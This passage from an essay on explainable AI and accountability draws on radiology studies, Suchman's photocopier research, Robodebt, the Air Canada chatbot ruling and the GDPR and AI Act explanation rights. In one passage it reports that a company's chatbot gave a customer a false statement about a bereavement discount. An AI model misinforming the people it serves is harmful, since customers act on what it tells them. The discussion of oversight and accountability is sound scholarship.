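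Interrogating a result didn't make the tool less opaque. Zooming in on a circled spot showed the lung specialists what it looked like, but not why the network had circled it. They were checking the patient, as Duke's nurses did when they opened a record.

The breast specialists asked the same question about their tool, and one couldn't see why it had marked some specks of calcium and ignored others that looked identical. But they usually took a quick look and moved on. The bone-age specialists had been keen to try their tool, which suggests that goodwill wasn't enough. When it gave an unexpected age, they wondered whether it was relying on the wrist bones, which some of them considered a poor guide, but they had no way to find out.

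The task probably explains much of the difference. The lung specialists worried most about missing a nodule, and a circle showed them where to look again. For the breast specialists, deciding whether an abnormality was cancerous was harder than finding it. A shape on the image didn't help with that decision, and it often marked something they had already judged harmless. A bone age sums up the whole hand in one number, so the radiologist has no particular place to look.

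Time must have mattered too, since nobody can study every mark in under three minutes. But the lung specialists were also overworked, and they made time because they thought the results were worth it. Experience may have reinforced each habit, since doctors rarely learn that a mark was right unless they investigate it.

The radiologist had to answer for the diagnosis in all three departments, so responsibility for errors doesn't explain the contrast. It does help explain why an unexplained disagreement was so troubling. One lung specialist asked, "How can you trust the machine that much?" At Duke the doctor was also responsible for the diagnosis, but the developers took responsibility for the tool, with the motto "You build it, you own it". Nurses and doctors there could take complaints to people they knew.

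The three departments differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. The breast-imaging tool may have been worse in daily use, and its users may have been right to ignore it. Lebovitz and colleagues couldn't tell, because they didn't have long-term records of patient outcomes. A hospital could learn more by giving some breast specialists extra time for each case and seeing whether they began to investigate the tool's marks.

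### Official adoption without actual use

All the radiologists opened their tools' results, so anyone who counted clicks would have concluded that they all used the tools. Organisational sociologists use the term **decoupling** for a gap between what an organisation officially adopts and what its staff do. John Meyer and Brian Rowan developed the idea in 1977 to explain why organisations adopt procedures that make them look modern or responsible and then carry on much as before.

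For *Algorithms in Practice* (2017), the sociologist Angèle Christin did fieldwork in web newsrooms, where software tracked how many people were reading each article, and in criminal courts, where scores estimated a defendant's risk of reoffending. In both settings, Christin found that the tools' actual effects differed from their intended ones. Some staff largely ignored the numbers. Others gamed the system to get the numbers they wanted, or criticised it openly.

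Decoupling isn't always a failure, since a judge who ignores a bad score may be protecting the defendant. But it makes official records a poor guide to who or what made a decision. Better explanations might win over people who object that they can't see where a score comes from, but they are less likely to persuade people who resist to protect their own discretion. Christin's research on newsrooms and courts suggests that this motive is common in professions that value independent judgement.

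### How a company's analysts judged two models

Before anyone relies on a model, a company often has to decide whether to try it. *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) examines such decisions at a large American e-commerce and media company. Samir Passi worked there as a data scientist for six months in 2017 and told his colleagues that he was also doing research. He and Steven Jackson drew on more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes.

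In one project, the data team tried to predict which customers would cancel a service. Only about 30 per cent of the customers the better model picked out went on to cancel, whereas one business analyst had hoped for 80 or 90. The data scientists replied that human behaviour is hard to predict. They also began ranking customers by risk instead of labelling them as likely or unlikely to leave. This was reasonable. If 5 per cent of customers normally cancel, for example, sales staff can use a list on which 30 per cent do so to decide whom to call first.

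A list of the inputs that the models weighted most heavily, though, convinced the analysts. They called the results useful within minutes, because several of the top inputs were things the business already watched. During the hour-long meeting, performance figures came up once and nobody inspected a customer's account. One analyst asked why an input he thought important was missing from the top ten. The project manager answered that the business might already be handling it so well that it no longer mattered.

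That may have been true, but if familiar inputs are a sign that the model is sound and missing ones only a sign that the business has changed, the list can never count against the model. The analysts also agreed to a much better test, a pilot to see whether fewer customers left.

The other project was for a subsidiary that helps people with poor credit to get car loans. A data scientist trained a neural network to predict whether an applicant's credit score was above 500, and reported 76 per cent accuracy. The business team weren't impressed by the figure and couldn't follow his description of the method. They wanted to know why the model reached particular decisions, but he couldn't tell them and considered the reasons "not that important". His director suggested that they trust the model for the time being and verify it in a pilot, but they weren't willing to trust it even temporarily.

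They may have been right for the wrong reason. The data scientist had reached 76 per cent only by deleting the people closest to the threshold, those with scores between 476 and 525. Asking about the test data would have revealed this, but seeing a list of sensible-looking inputs would not. The two projects show that an explanation can help get a model into a trial and that the lack of one can keep it out, but we can infer little from either outcome about which model was better.

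People who do such work regularly explain models to clients and colleagues. Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Who needs to know what, when?*, interviewed 30 people at another technology company. The interviewees described adjusting their explanations for clients who knew little about AI and worrying about revealing too much. The study included no interviews with clients, so it covers only one side of these conversations.

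Meeting as a group may also affect how carefully people read an explanation. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) gave 43 people explanations of an Austrian algorithm that predicts jobseekers' chances of finding work, and asked them whether a public agency should use it. Groups were better at finding arguments for and against, but people working alone studied the explanations in more depth and did better on the researchers' tasks. The analysts might have questioned the list of inputs more closely if each had first read it alone.

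### When explanations are too convincing

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use interpretability tools, including SHAP, and surveyed 197. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. This is a reason to doubt that experts can check explanations on everyone else's behalf.

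Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022), in *Sensible AI*, suggest a reason taken from the organisational theorist Karl Weick. He argued that when people encounter something unexpected, they look for an explanation plausible enough to let them get on with their work, and then have little reason to search for a more accurate one. The meeting about cancelled services fits this description, but Kaur and colleagues present the idea as a proposal and illustrate it with examples they wrote themselves.

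Fieldworkers usually can't tell whether people trusted the right outputs, because nobody on the site knows which outputs were wrong. Experiments can test this because the researchers know the correct answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's answers improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

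Ribeiro and colleagues found that explanations lowered people's trust in a bad model, which used snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. That fault is obvious once someone points it out, but many wrong answers come with reasons that look sensible.

People who answer test questions for a researcher have less at stake than doctors, and doctors can rely on AI too little rather than too much. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) cites an experiment in which 227 radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's assessments of chest X-rays. Reliance therefore seems to depend on who is judging and what they already know, as well as on whether the AI provides an explanation.

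### Five years of alerts about blood clots

Most of the workplace observation described so far took place in 2019 or earlier, in a handful of American organisations. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues have more recent evidence on a much larger scale, although it comes from the records of another American hospital system instead of from watching people. Between 2019 and 2022, eight sites began using a tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The records cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists. When the tool detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and marks the suspicious area with a heat map.

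Radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots that the tool reported in the first year and 12 per cent in the second, after which the rate levelled off. They may have learned when the tool was reliable, or they may have fallen into automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine. The records don't show which, but independent specialists could help to find out by rereading a sample of flagged scans from both years. If the radiologists had learned, they should have accepted more of the real clots in the second year while still rejecting the false ones, whereas if they were deferring, they would have accepted more of both.

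Individual radiologists also varied widely around the averages. Some rejected half of the reported clots, while others accepted nearly all of them. When the tool reported a clot, radiologists who moved the cursor over about a quarter of the alerts agreed with it 91 per cent of the time. Those who did this for 8 per cent of alerts and those who did it for 45 per cent both agreed 81 per cent of the time. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the least engaged radiologists bypassed the tool and the most engaged examined its results critically.

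Cursor movements are a crude measure of attention. But if that interpretation is right, radiologists using the same tool for the same task differed in much the same way as the breast and lung specialists did. The tool's design and the nature of the task would then explain only part of what Lebovitz and colleagues saw.

It is still hard to say whether the growing trust was deserved. Only 3.8 per cent of the patients whose first scan the tool had read came back for another within 30 days, and treatment may have dissolved some clots by then. Death rates stayed roughly the same after the tool arrived, while the number of these scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. This is some reassurance that the tool did no serious harm, but it doesn't show whether the radiologist or the tool was right when they disagreed. Charles Kahn, who edits a journal on AI in radiology, told Knowable Magazine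 that such disagreements remain "really challenging for us".

A language model can at least give a reason when a doctor asks for one, which none of the hospital tools in these studies could do. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Robert Korom and colleagues from OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health studied a language model that reviews clinicians' decisions during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. They compared visits with and without the model, 39,849 in total, at 15 clinics. According to independent doctors who rated the visits, clinicians with the model made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors.

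Korom and colleagues say that these results depended on fitting the tool to the clinicians' routine and actively encouraging them to use it. Duke's experience was similar, though in a different country and with a much older kind of system. OpenAI had an interest in a good result, so an independent repetition would be valuable. The error rates don't measure how clinicians used the model's written reasons. Researchers would have to watch clinicians at work to learn whether they check those reasons against the patient or accept them because they are well written.

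## Explanation as a way of holding someone to account

Clinicians want reasons from a model because they have to decide what to do next. People also ask for reasons after a decision, to challenge it or to find out who was at fault. Many researchers expect explanations to help with this too, and say that explainable systems will be more accountable. But social scientists use "accountable" in two different senses, and a system can be accountable in one sense but not the other.

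### Two meanings of accountability

The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel founded ethnomethodology, the study of the everyday methods people use to make sense of one another. In 1967 he called ordinary activities "account-able", meaning that people carry them out in ways that let others see, and say, what they are doing. Someone who stands behind the last person at a bus stop both joins the queue and shows everyone that she has joined it. Onlookers recognise this because they know how to queue themselves, so nobody has to justify what they are doing.

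In a widely used 2007 definition, the political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability in the political sense as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For example, a minister answers to parliament.

Suppose a man loses his job and claims unemployment benefit. A program compares his claim with tax records and refuses it because his former employer paid him 1,900 euros in March and the limit is 1,200. The letter gives both figures, and the clerk at the counter can tell him what the refusal code means. Everyone can see and describe what happened, so the system passes Garfinkel's test. But 1,100 euros of the March payment was back pay for January, and when he asks why it counts towards March, the clerk can only read the screen to him. A contractor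 wrote the rule, and the helpline repeats the letter. He understands the refusal but has no forum to take it to, because nobody has a duty to reply or the power to change the result.

Conversely, if an unreadable neural network had refused him, a tribunal could still require the agency to show that he earned too much, and could reject its figures and order it to pay. The tribunal would need reasons for the decision, but not necessarily an explanation of how the network works. Such an explanation matters more when someone wants to know whether the network makes the same mistake with other people.

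### A photocopier that was meant to explain itself

Even the first kind of accountability is hard to build into a machine. In the early 1980s, Xerox heard that customers found one of its photocopiers "too complicated", which puzzled its designers. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at the company's Palo Alto research centre, watched new users in offices for about 20 hours. The users were visibly confused, and she was confused too. A colleague then designed an "expert help system", a program that displayed instructions on a screen attached to the copier. For her report *Plans and Situated Actions*, which became a well-known book two years later, Suchman (1985) analysed videotapes of people using the system for the first time. Many worked in pairs, so they had to tell each other what they thought was going on.

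Suchman points out that designers meant two things by a "self-explanatory" machine. One was that people could work out from the machine itself what its designer intended. The other, more ambitious, was that the machine could explain itself as a human coach would, by understanding what the learner was doing.

Users answered the help system's questions about their originals and the copies they wanted, and it then selected a plan for the job. It displayed one set of instructions at a time and moved on when its sensors detected a certain effect, such as a closed cover. The program therefore treated everyone as if they were following its plan. This often worked well, for example when someone had already done a step and the program skipped the instruction for it.

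It failed with two users who wanted four copies of a document with several loose pages. The instructions on the display were to put all their originals in the document handler. They put in only the first page, as people did with older copiers. The sensors registered a document, and the machine made four copies of page one. "So it made four of the first?" one of them asked. The display showed that the copies had been made, which she took as a yes. She then swapped the first page for the second. But the program would not continue until the handler was empty, so it displayed an instruction to remove the original. She had just removed one, and took the instruction as confirmation. She waited for copies of page two, but the machine made none.

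Suchman calls this a garden path, because the error looked like success until it was too late to trace it. She also describes false alarms. Two users who wanted five copies of a bound document found a single sheet in the tray and thought they had made a mistake, but the machine had to produce one master copy before it could make the five.

To find out why the program missed such misunderstandings, she arranged her transcripts in four columns: everything the users said and did that the machine could not register, the few actions it could register, what the machine displayed, and the designer's reasons for what it displayed. Nearly all the evidence of trouble was in the first column. Anyone nearby who knew the copier would have heard "four of the first" and stepped in, but the sensors registered only that there was paper in the handler.

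Suchman concedes that designers could have caught this particular error by testing whether the handler held more than one page, but adds that other versions of the problem would be harder to test for. Her study shows that clear instructions can leave users with a confident but mistaken idea of what a machine has done. It doesn't show how often such failures occur, because it covers one early system and only first-time users.

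### When a machine can answer questions

Unlike the copier, a chatbot could give a useful answer if the user typed "So it made four of the first?", and many current models could also examine a photograph of the tray. But a person who doesn't know that she has misunderstood has no reason to ask, and if she does ask, she may accept a wrong answer.

Suchman retells an experiment in which Garfinkel had students ask a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The counsellor answered at random, but the students found sensible advice in the replies. When two answers contradicted each other, they decided that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had a deeper purpose. Suchman uses the result to explain the success of DOCTOR, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist.

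Language models don't answer at random, so the experiment is an extreme case, but it is still a reason to treat people's satisfaction with an explanation as weak evidence that the explanation is correct. A chatbot that can't see the record of the benefit decision could write a fluent paragraph about income limits and never mention the back pay. One that can see the record might explain the decision accurately, but the claimant would still need someone with the power to change it.

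In *Explanation as a social practice*, Rohlfing and colleagues (2021) offer a theory of what a better explainer would do. They argue that most work on explainable AI (XAI) treats the listener as passive, takes too narrow a view of the social process, and does not distinguish between kinds of understanding. In their account, the explainer and listener build understanding together. The explainer keeps checking what the listener has grasped (monitoring) and adjusts the help to suit (scaffolding), using the listener's cues, such as a frown or a question, to decide what to do next. Suchman's human coach can adjust to a listener in this way, but the copier could not.

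*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023), by some members of the same research group, distinguishes two possible results of an explanation, comprehension (knowing that something is so) and "enabledness" (knowing how to do something). Each can be shallow or deep. The paper's example is a short program that prints a song about 99 bottles. A beginner may be able to make it start at 77 without noticing that it will eventually print "1 bottles". The benefit claimant has the opposite problem, because he knows that the March payment put him over the limit but not how to get part of it assigned to January. If an evaluation measured only whether he understood the letter, the letter would count as a success.

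These papers are conceptual, and experiments on explanation by conversation give them limited support. Slack and colleagues (2023) built TalkToModel, which turns a user's question into a calculation on the model and reports the result. In their evaluation, 73 per cent of healthcare workers said they would choose it over a point-and-click tool. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study of 306 people, who relied too much on an AI's advice whether they had a dashboard of explanations or a conversational assistant. Adding a language model to the assistant made this worse. The researchers suspect that people overestimated how well they understood the system, as Garfinkel's students did. In both studies people asked and the program answered, so neither tested whether a program can notice that its listener has misunderstood, which is central to the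 theory.

Experts can also produce explanations together. At a conference panel organised by Pridmore and Gonçalves (2024), researchers reported on a team developing AI for patients with several long-term conditions. Patients had asked for the work to be explainable, so the team ran SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs. Clinicians disputed the results, arguing that some features were only stand-ins for age. The team reached its interpretation by arguing in meetings, which a patient who saw only the final chart would not know.

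### Why seeing inside a system is not enough

Calls for accountability often assume that people who can see how a system works can control it. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists ten limits to this ideal of transparency, which overlap and rest on roughly four premises.

| Premise | Limits that rest on it |
|---|---|
| Information alone gives nobody the power to act | Disclosure may have no link to power; it may leave individuals to find and fix problems alone |
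| People who disclose things influence what others see | They can hide something in a flood of documents; professionals can guard their expertise; debate can shrink to a choice between full secrecy and full openness |
| Seeing is different from understanding | Disclosure can favour looking over learning; even a system's builders may be unable to read it; a system changes over time |
| Openness has costs and uncertain benefits | It can expose vulnerable people to harm; it doesn't necessarily build trust |

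An Australian scheme that critics called Robodebt illustrates the first premise. From the mid-2010s, the government compared benefit records with annual income data from the tax office. If people didn't supply details of their pay, the system spread their yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second, when she was on benefits. Averaging gives her $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she correctly reported no income, so the system calculates that she owes money.

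Anyone can follow this arithmetic and see what is wrong with it. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme, which continued until a Federal Court case in late 2019. So people had an explanation, and individual claimants had a forum, but for more than two years the tribunal's rulings had no consequences for the scheme as a whole. Johnson, an ethicist at the University of Virginia, argues that public debate about algorithms focuses too narrowly on opacity, and Robodebt supports her argument because opacity was hardly the problem there.

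Ananny and Crawford's list of limits is a weaker argument against treating transparency as one requirement among others. Most of the items describe what disclosure *can* do or fail to do, without indicating how often it fails. A forum that can't find out what a system does will also struggle to judge it. Ananny and Crawford accept some of this, because they want to use the limits to design better forms of accountability.

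In *Transparent to Whom?*, Kemper and Kolkman (2019) conclude that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience, meaning people able and willing to question it. When exams in England were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, the exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had predicted, lowering nearly 40 per cent of them. The regulator published a report of more than 300 pages on results day, and critics quickly pointed out that small classes, which are more common in private schools, had largely kept their teachers' grades. Students protested, and the government abandoned the adjusted grades within days.

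The students received their results on the same morning, could compare them, and had teachers, statisticians and newspapers on their side. Robodebt recipients each received a private demand and might not have known anyone else who had one. The comparison suggests that publishing the method helped in England because an audience already existed. The lowered grades alone might have started the protests, but the report helped critics explain what had gone wrong.

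### An ethics board for a surveillance system

The sociologist Daniel Neyland tried to provide an audience before a system came into use. He joined a European project with a €2.8 million grant to develop "ethical" video surveillance for airports and railway stations. Its designers promised to show operators less footage, delete most of it automatically, and use only existing algorithms. *Bearing Account-able Witness to the Ethical Algorithmic System* (Neyland, 2016) describes how he studied the system's accountability in Garfinkel's sense, by recording how it and its users would interpret a station. He then presented this to an ethics board, which provided accountability closer to the political sense.

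The software looked for people in forbidden areas, people moving in the wrong direction, and abandoned luggage. It sent a luggage alert if a person and an object separated, the object stopped moving, and the two stayed a set distance apart for a set time, perhaps 10 metres for 60 seconds. Operators would see a line of text instead of a bank of screens, and could open a clip of a few seconds. They objected that a picture of a bag was little use unless they knew who had left it. The computer scientists therefore added a tool for tracing a person's route through other footage, which meant showing operators more footage.

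The seven-member ethics board included a Member of the European Parliament, data protection officials and civil liberties campaigners. Its members asked whether the system profiled people and how long it would keep someone tagged as a suspect. In response, the designers prevented anyone from loading earlier data about a person and made the system delete its records of people's dimensions along with the video.

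The system was hard to report on because it kept changing. Its software classified glare on shiny airport floors as abandoned luggage, so programmers altered the code. The board then had to consider how much the programmers could change an algorithm before they broke the promise to use no new ones. In tests, the deletion program often left some files behind. One board member also asked how Neyland could remain impartial, since he was part of the project he was describing. In response, he brought the designers, the system's users and the deletion logs to the meetings, so that the board did not have to rely on him alone.

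The board obtained information and asked good questions early enough to alter the design, which is more than most outside auditors of AI manage. It was less able to impose consequences. Neyland reports that its questions went back to the team and into public reports, but he describes no power to stop the project or penalise anyone. Passengers were represented only indirectly, and the board met just three times. Neyland's own account is also the main evidence that the arrangement worked.

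### Showing who used a system, and how

A board that meets occasionally can't help a clerk with today's claims. *Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021), which Ehsan and Riedl wrote with three researchers at IBM, proposes **social transparency** for everyday use. The system would attach to each recommendation a record of how other people had dealt with earlier ones, showing who they were, what they did, when and why.

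In one example, a salesperson uses an AI tool that recommends a price for a large contract. She studies the tool's explanations, finds them sound, and loses the contract to a competitor. She might have learned from colleagues' notes that the client had a tight budget, or that a pandemic had changed the market and made the recommendation unreliable. An explanation of the model's calculations could not have included these facts because the model never had them.

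Ehsan and colleagues interviewed 29 AI users and practitioners about an imagined system of this kind. They concluded that the notes could provide context about the AI, the particular decision and the organisation. They think this could help people judge when to trust a recommendation, make better decisions and act together. The interviews are useful evidence of what people expect, but they can't show that decisions would improve, because nobody used a working system in their daily job.

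In the benefit office, a clerk might read that two colleagues had reversed similar refusals because the tax records put back pay in the wrong month. That would help more than a chart confirming that the March payment was decisive. But if the colleagues had been wrong, their notes could spread a bad habit. The claimant would not see the notes unless the agency let him, so the clerk would be better informed but no more answerable to him. Recording names creates another risk, because when a decision turns out badly, the record identifies the person who accepted the recommendation but not the people who designed the system.

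### The moral crumple zone

Elish, the anthropologist who studied Duke's sepsis system, named this risk in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a **moral crumple zone**, the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, although she had little control over it. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it rather than the operator.

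One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut, much as the copier's users took a new instruction to mean that the last step had worked. The operators made the accident worse by cutting back the emergency cooling, and much of the blame fell on them.

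Operators are sometimes also partly at fault. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for using software that made no allowance for people crossing away from a junction. Prosecutors declined to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Elish's idea fits this case if it means that Vasquez's blame was out of proportion to her control. It would go too far if it excused every operator of an automated system.

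Explanations could make the problem worse. Suppose the agency shows its clerk a chart of the reasons for each refusal and asks her to confirm the decision. After a scandal, managers can say that a person saw the reasons and agreed. If she had two minutes for each case and no authority to overrule the program, the chart made her responsible for decisions she couldn't control. Ehsan and colleagues cite studies that found little evidence that explanations make people feel more in control of AI systems. Before blaming the clerk, an investigator should ask whether she had the time, knowledge and authority to reach a different decision.

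### Whether shared responsibility disappears

Critics of science and technology studies (STS) often have the opposite worry, that the field spreads responsibility so widely that nobody has any. Many STS researchers treat an action as the product of a network of people, machines and rules. Neyland starts from this position when he doubts that algorithms have power on their own. In the benefit case, the network includes the tax office, the former employer, the contractor, the ministry and the clerk, and each can blame the others.

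Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, called this the problem of "many hands" in 1996. She described three other barriers to accountability in computing: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which Nissenbaum wrote with Cooper, Moss and others, returns to these barriers and argues that machine learning presents new challenges. For example, an agency can now describe a wrongful refusal as part of a normal error rate. Even insiders may find the network hard to follow. Researchers on Pridmore and Gonçalves's panel who studied a British financial company concluded that its organisational complexity, more than its models, made explanation difficult.

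A long list of causes doesn't cancel anyone's duty. Even if the contractor wrote a bad rule, the ministry may still owe the claimant an answer for using it. Johnson describes accountability as a social practice involving actors, forums, and shared beliefs and norms. If that is right, people can decide who must answer for a system without first working out who or what caused each of its outputs.

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a false statement by its chatbot without needing to know how the chatbot had produced it. The chatbot had told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a discount for bereaved travellers after his trip. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ruled that the company was responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

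The critics are still right that describing a network doesn't establish who *ought* to answer for it, so STS researchers have to draw on law, ethics or politics to decide that. Neyland writes that his project distributed accountability among its members and the board, but he doesn't identify anyone who would owe redress to a passenger the system wrongly flagged.

Existing roles may sometimes supply the answer. Another study on the 2024 panel drew on interviews with 28 people, including designers, users and regulators, about an educational health game for adolescents and a social media application. Most didn't want detailed explanations, citing worries about privacy. Unlike most of the others, school staff said they were responsible for harm the AI system might cause. But the stakes in a health game are low, and staff might be less willing to accept blame for a system that could ruin someone.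 In the benefit office, an official with a duty to reply and the authority to move the back pay to January could settle the man's claim without any explanation of the program beyond the letter. She would need to know how the program worked, though, to find everyone else it had refused for the same reason.

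## How law and standards fix what counts as an explanation

European law gives some people a right to an explanation, even though an official who can correct a benefit decision may not need to explain the program behind it. Courts, legislators and standards committees therefore have to decide what counts as an explanation, although researchers have not agreed. An official text could bring about closure by choosing one meaning that everyone adopts, or it could be loose enough for each group to keep its own.

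### Cooperating without agreeing

In *Institutional Ecology, "Translations" and Boundary Objects* (1989), the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer studied the early decades of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about how the environment drives evolution. Amateur collectors wanted to preserve a record of Californian wildlife, and trappers wanted money. Grinnell needed them to keep standard records of where and when they had caught each animal, but they didn't have to accept his theory. Star and Griesemer use the term **boundary object** for something, such as a museum specimen, that several groups use differently while agreeing that it is the same thing.

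Almost any word means different things to different people, so the concept is useful only where the shared thing helps the groups get work done. The museum's groups also had compatible aims, but a bank and an applicant it has refused may not have them, and a shared word can then hide their conflict.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading European case on explanation is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, rated her as not creditworthy enough. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the scoring company to explain the logic of the assessment. The scoring company had already given her a score and told her that it had weighted certain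 social and demographic data equally. It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything else.

In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough. The company told her nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that she had received all the information she was entitled to. CK then went to court herself. The Vienna administrative court noticed that the information she had received suggested very good credit standing, whereas the actual assessment was that she could not pay 10 euros a month.

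An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the company should disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. So that she could check this, he also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the law required.

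The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. However complex the calculation was, the explanation had to be concise and intelligible, and it had to let her understand which of her data the company had used and how. The company also had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the result it had sent her.

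The judges ruled that a company can't simply hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the process in detail, because neither explanation is concise and intelligible. A printout of a network's weights would be insufficient for the same reasons. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual.

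They also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. If a company thinks an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. They seem to rule out explaining a neural network with a simple decision tree that imitates it but works differently. However, the judges did not adopt the expert's list of other people's scores, or say that CK must be able to check the explanation herself. The GDPR lets the data protection authority demand the information needed for a check, but somebody first has to suspect that the explanation is wrong. CK had an unusually clear warning, because the explanation she received contradicted the decision.

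### What the judges closed and what they left open

The ruling ended a dispute over whether the GDPR contains a binding right to an explanation of an individual decision. In 2017 the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and the philosophers Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it contained no such right. The word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's introductory recitals. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that year that a right to meaningful information about a decision's logic amounts to a right to an explanation. The CJEU used the relevant recital to interpret the binding text and found "a genuine right to an explanation". Courts across the EU now have to start from that finding, whether or not it persuaded everyone.

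The regulation is equally binding in all the EU's official languages, and the judges noted that the word for "meaningful" differs in sense between versions. The Dutch and Portuguese words mean roughly "useful", the Romanian means "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish put more weight on importance. The English and German words can refer to how intelligible the information is or to its value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary and took all of them into account.

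The phrase worked like a boundary object while each country read its own version, and the judges kept its several meanings instead of choosing one. Keeping them all demands more of companies, since an explanation has to be useful, relevant and intelligible rather than only intelligible. But an explanation can meet one requirement and fail another. The expert's formula would have been relevant to checking the score but useless to most customers.

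Wachter, Mittelstadt and the computer scientist Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations, the kind the judges suggested, in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018), with the GDPR in mind. They argued that people could use them to understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without companies having to disclose how the model works. Computer scientists then developed many ways of calculating counterfactuals.

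In *States of Knowledge* (2004), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, uses the term **co-production** for this kind of history, in which people make knowledge and social order together, so that neither fully explains the other. Clark Miller's chapter in the book gives an example from climate science. As scientists came to describe the climate as one global system, governments set up global bodies to deal with it, and those bodies supported research on the global system. In the same way, a new legal right gave researchers a reason to develop counterfactuals, and judges later suggested something similar as a way to satisfy that right.

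Co-production is easy to claim, because law and research nearly always influence each other to some degree. The claim explains something only if a researcher can trace the influence in both directions. The 2018 paper clearly shows the law's influence, but the evidence that the paper influenced the law is weaker. The judgment doesn't cite it, and a judge could easily think to ask what would have changed a decision without having read the paper.

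### Two provisions of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, adds rules for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, including credit scoring. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system, from deployers, who use it. The European Commission's *Article 13* and *Article 86* reproduce the current text of the Act's two main provisions on explanation.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 13 | AI Act, Article 86 |
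|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information | The person assessed | The deployer, such as a bank | The person affected by the decision |
| Who must give it | Whoever controls the data processing | The provider | The deployer |
| What they must give | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" | A system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, with instructions | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements |
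| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones with serious effects | No particular decision; it covers high-risk systems | Ones based on a high-risk system's output, with serious effects |
| Applies from | May 2018 | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2026, on its wording |

Article 13 gives a refused applicant nothing directly. It requires a system's instructions to cover its accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Engineers have tended to read this as referring to their own tools. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide to complying with the article, presents explainability techniques as a way to meet several of the article's requirements. But the article names no technique, and much of the information it requires resembles the contents of the "Model Facts" sheet that Duke's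 hospital gave its nurses, which stated that the model did not explain its scores.

Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation, which can apply even when a loan officer makes the final decision on the basis of a score. The explanation must cover the main elements of the *decision*, which might include the officer's own reasons. Accurately describing the model might therefore not be enough, and a good explanation of the decision might need only a sentence about the model. The right covers only the uses on the Act's high-risk list, except critical infrastructure. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so a fully automated refusal would normally come under the GDPR.

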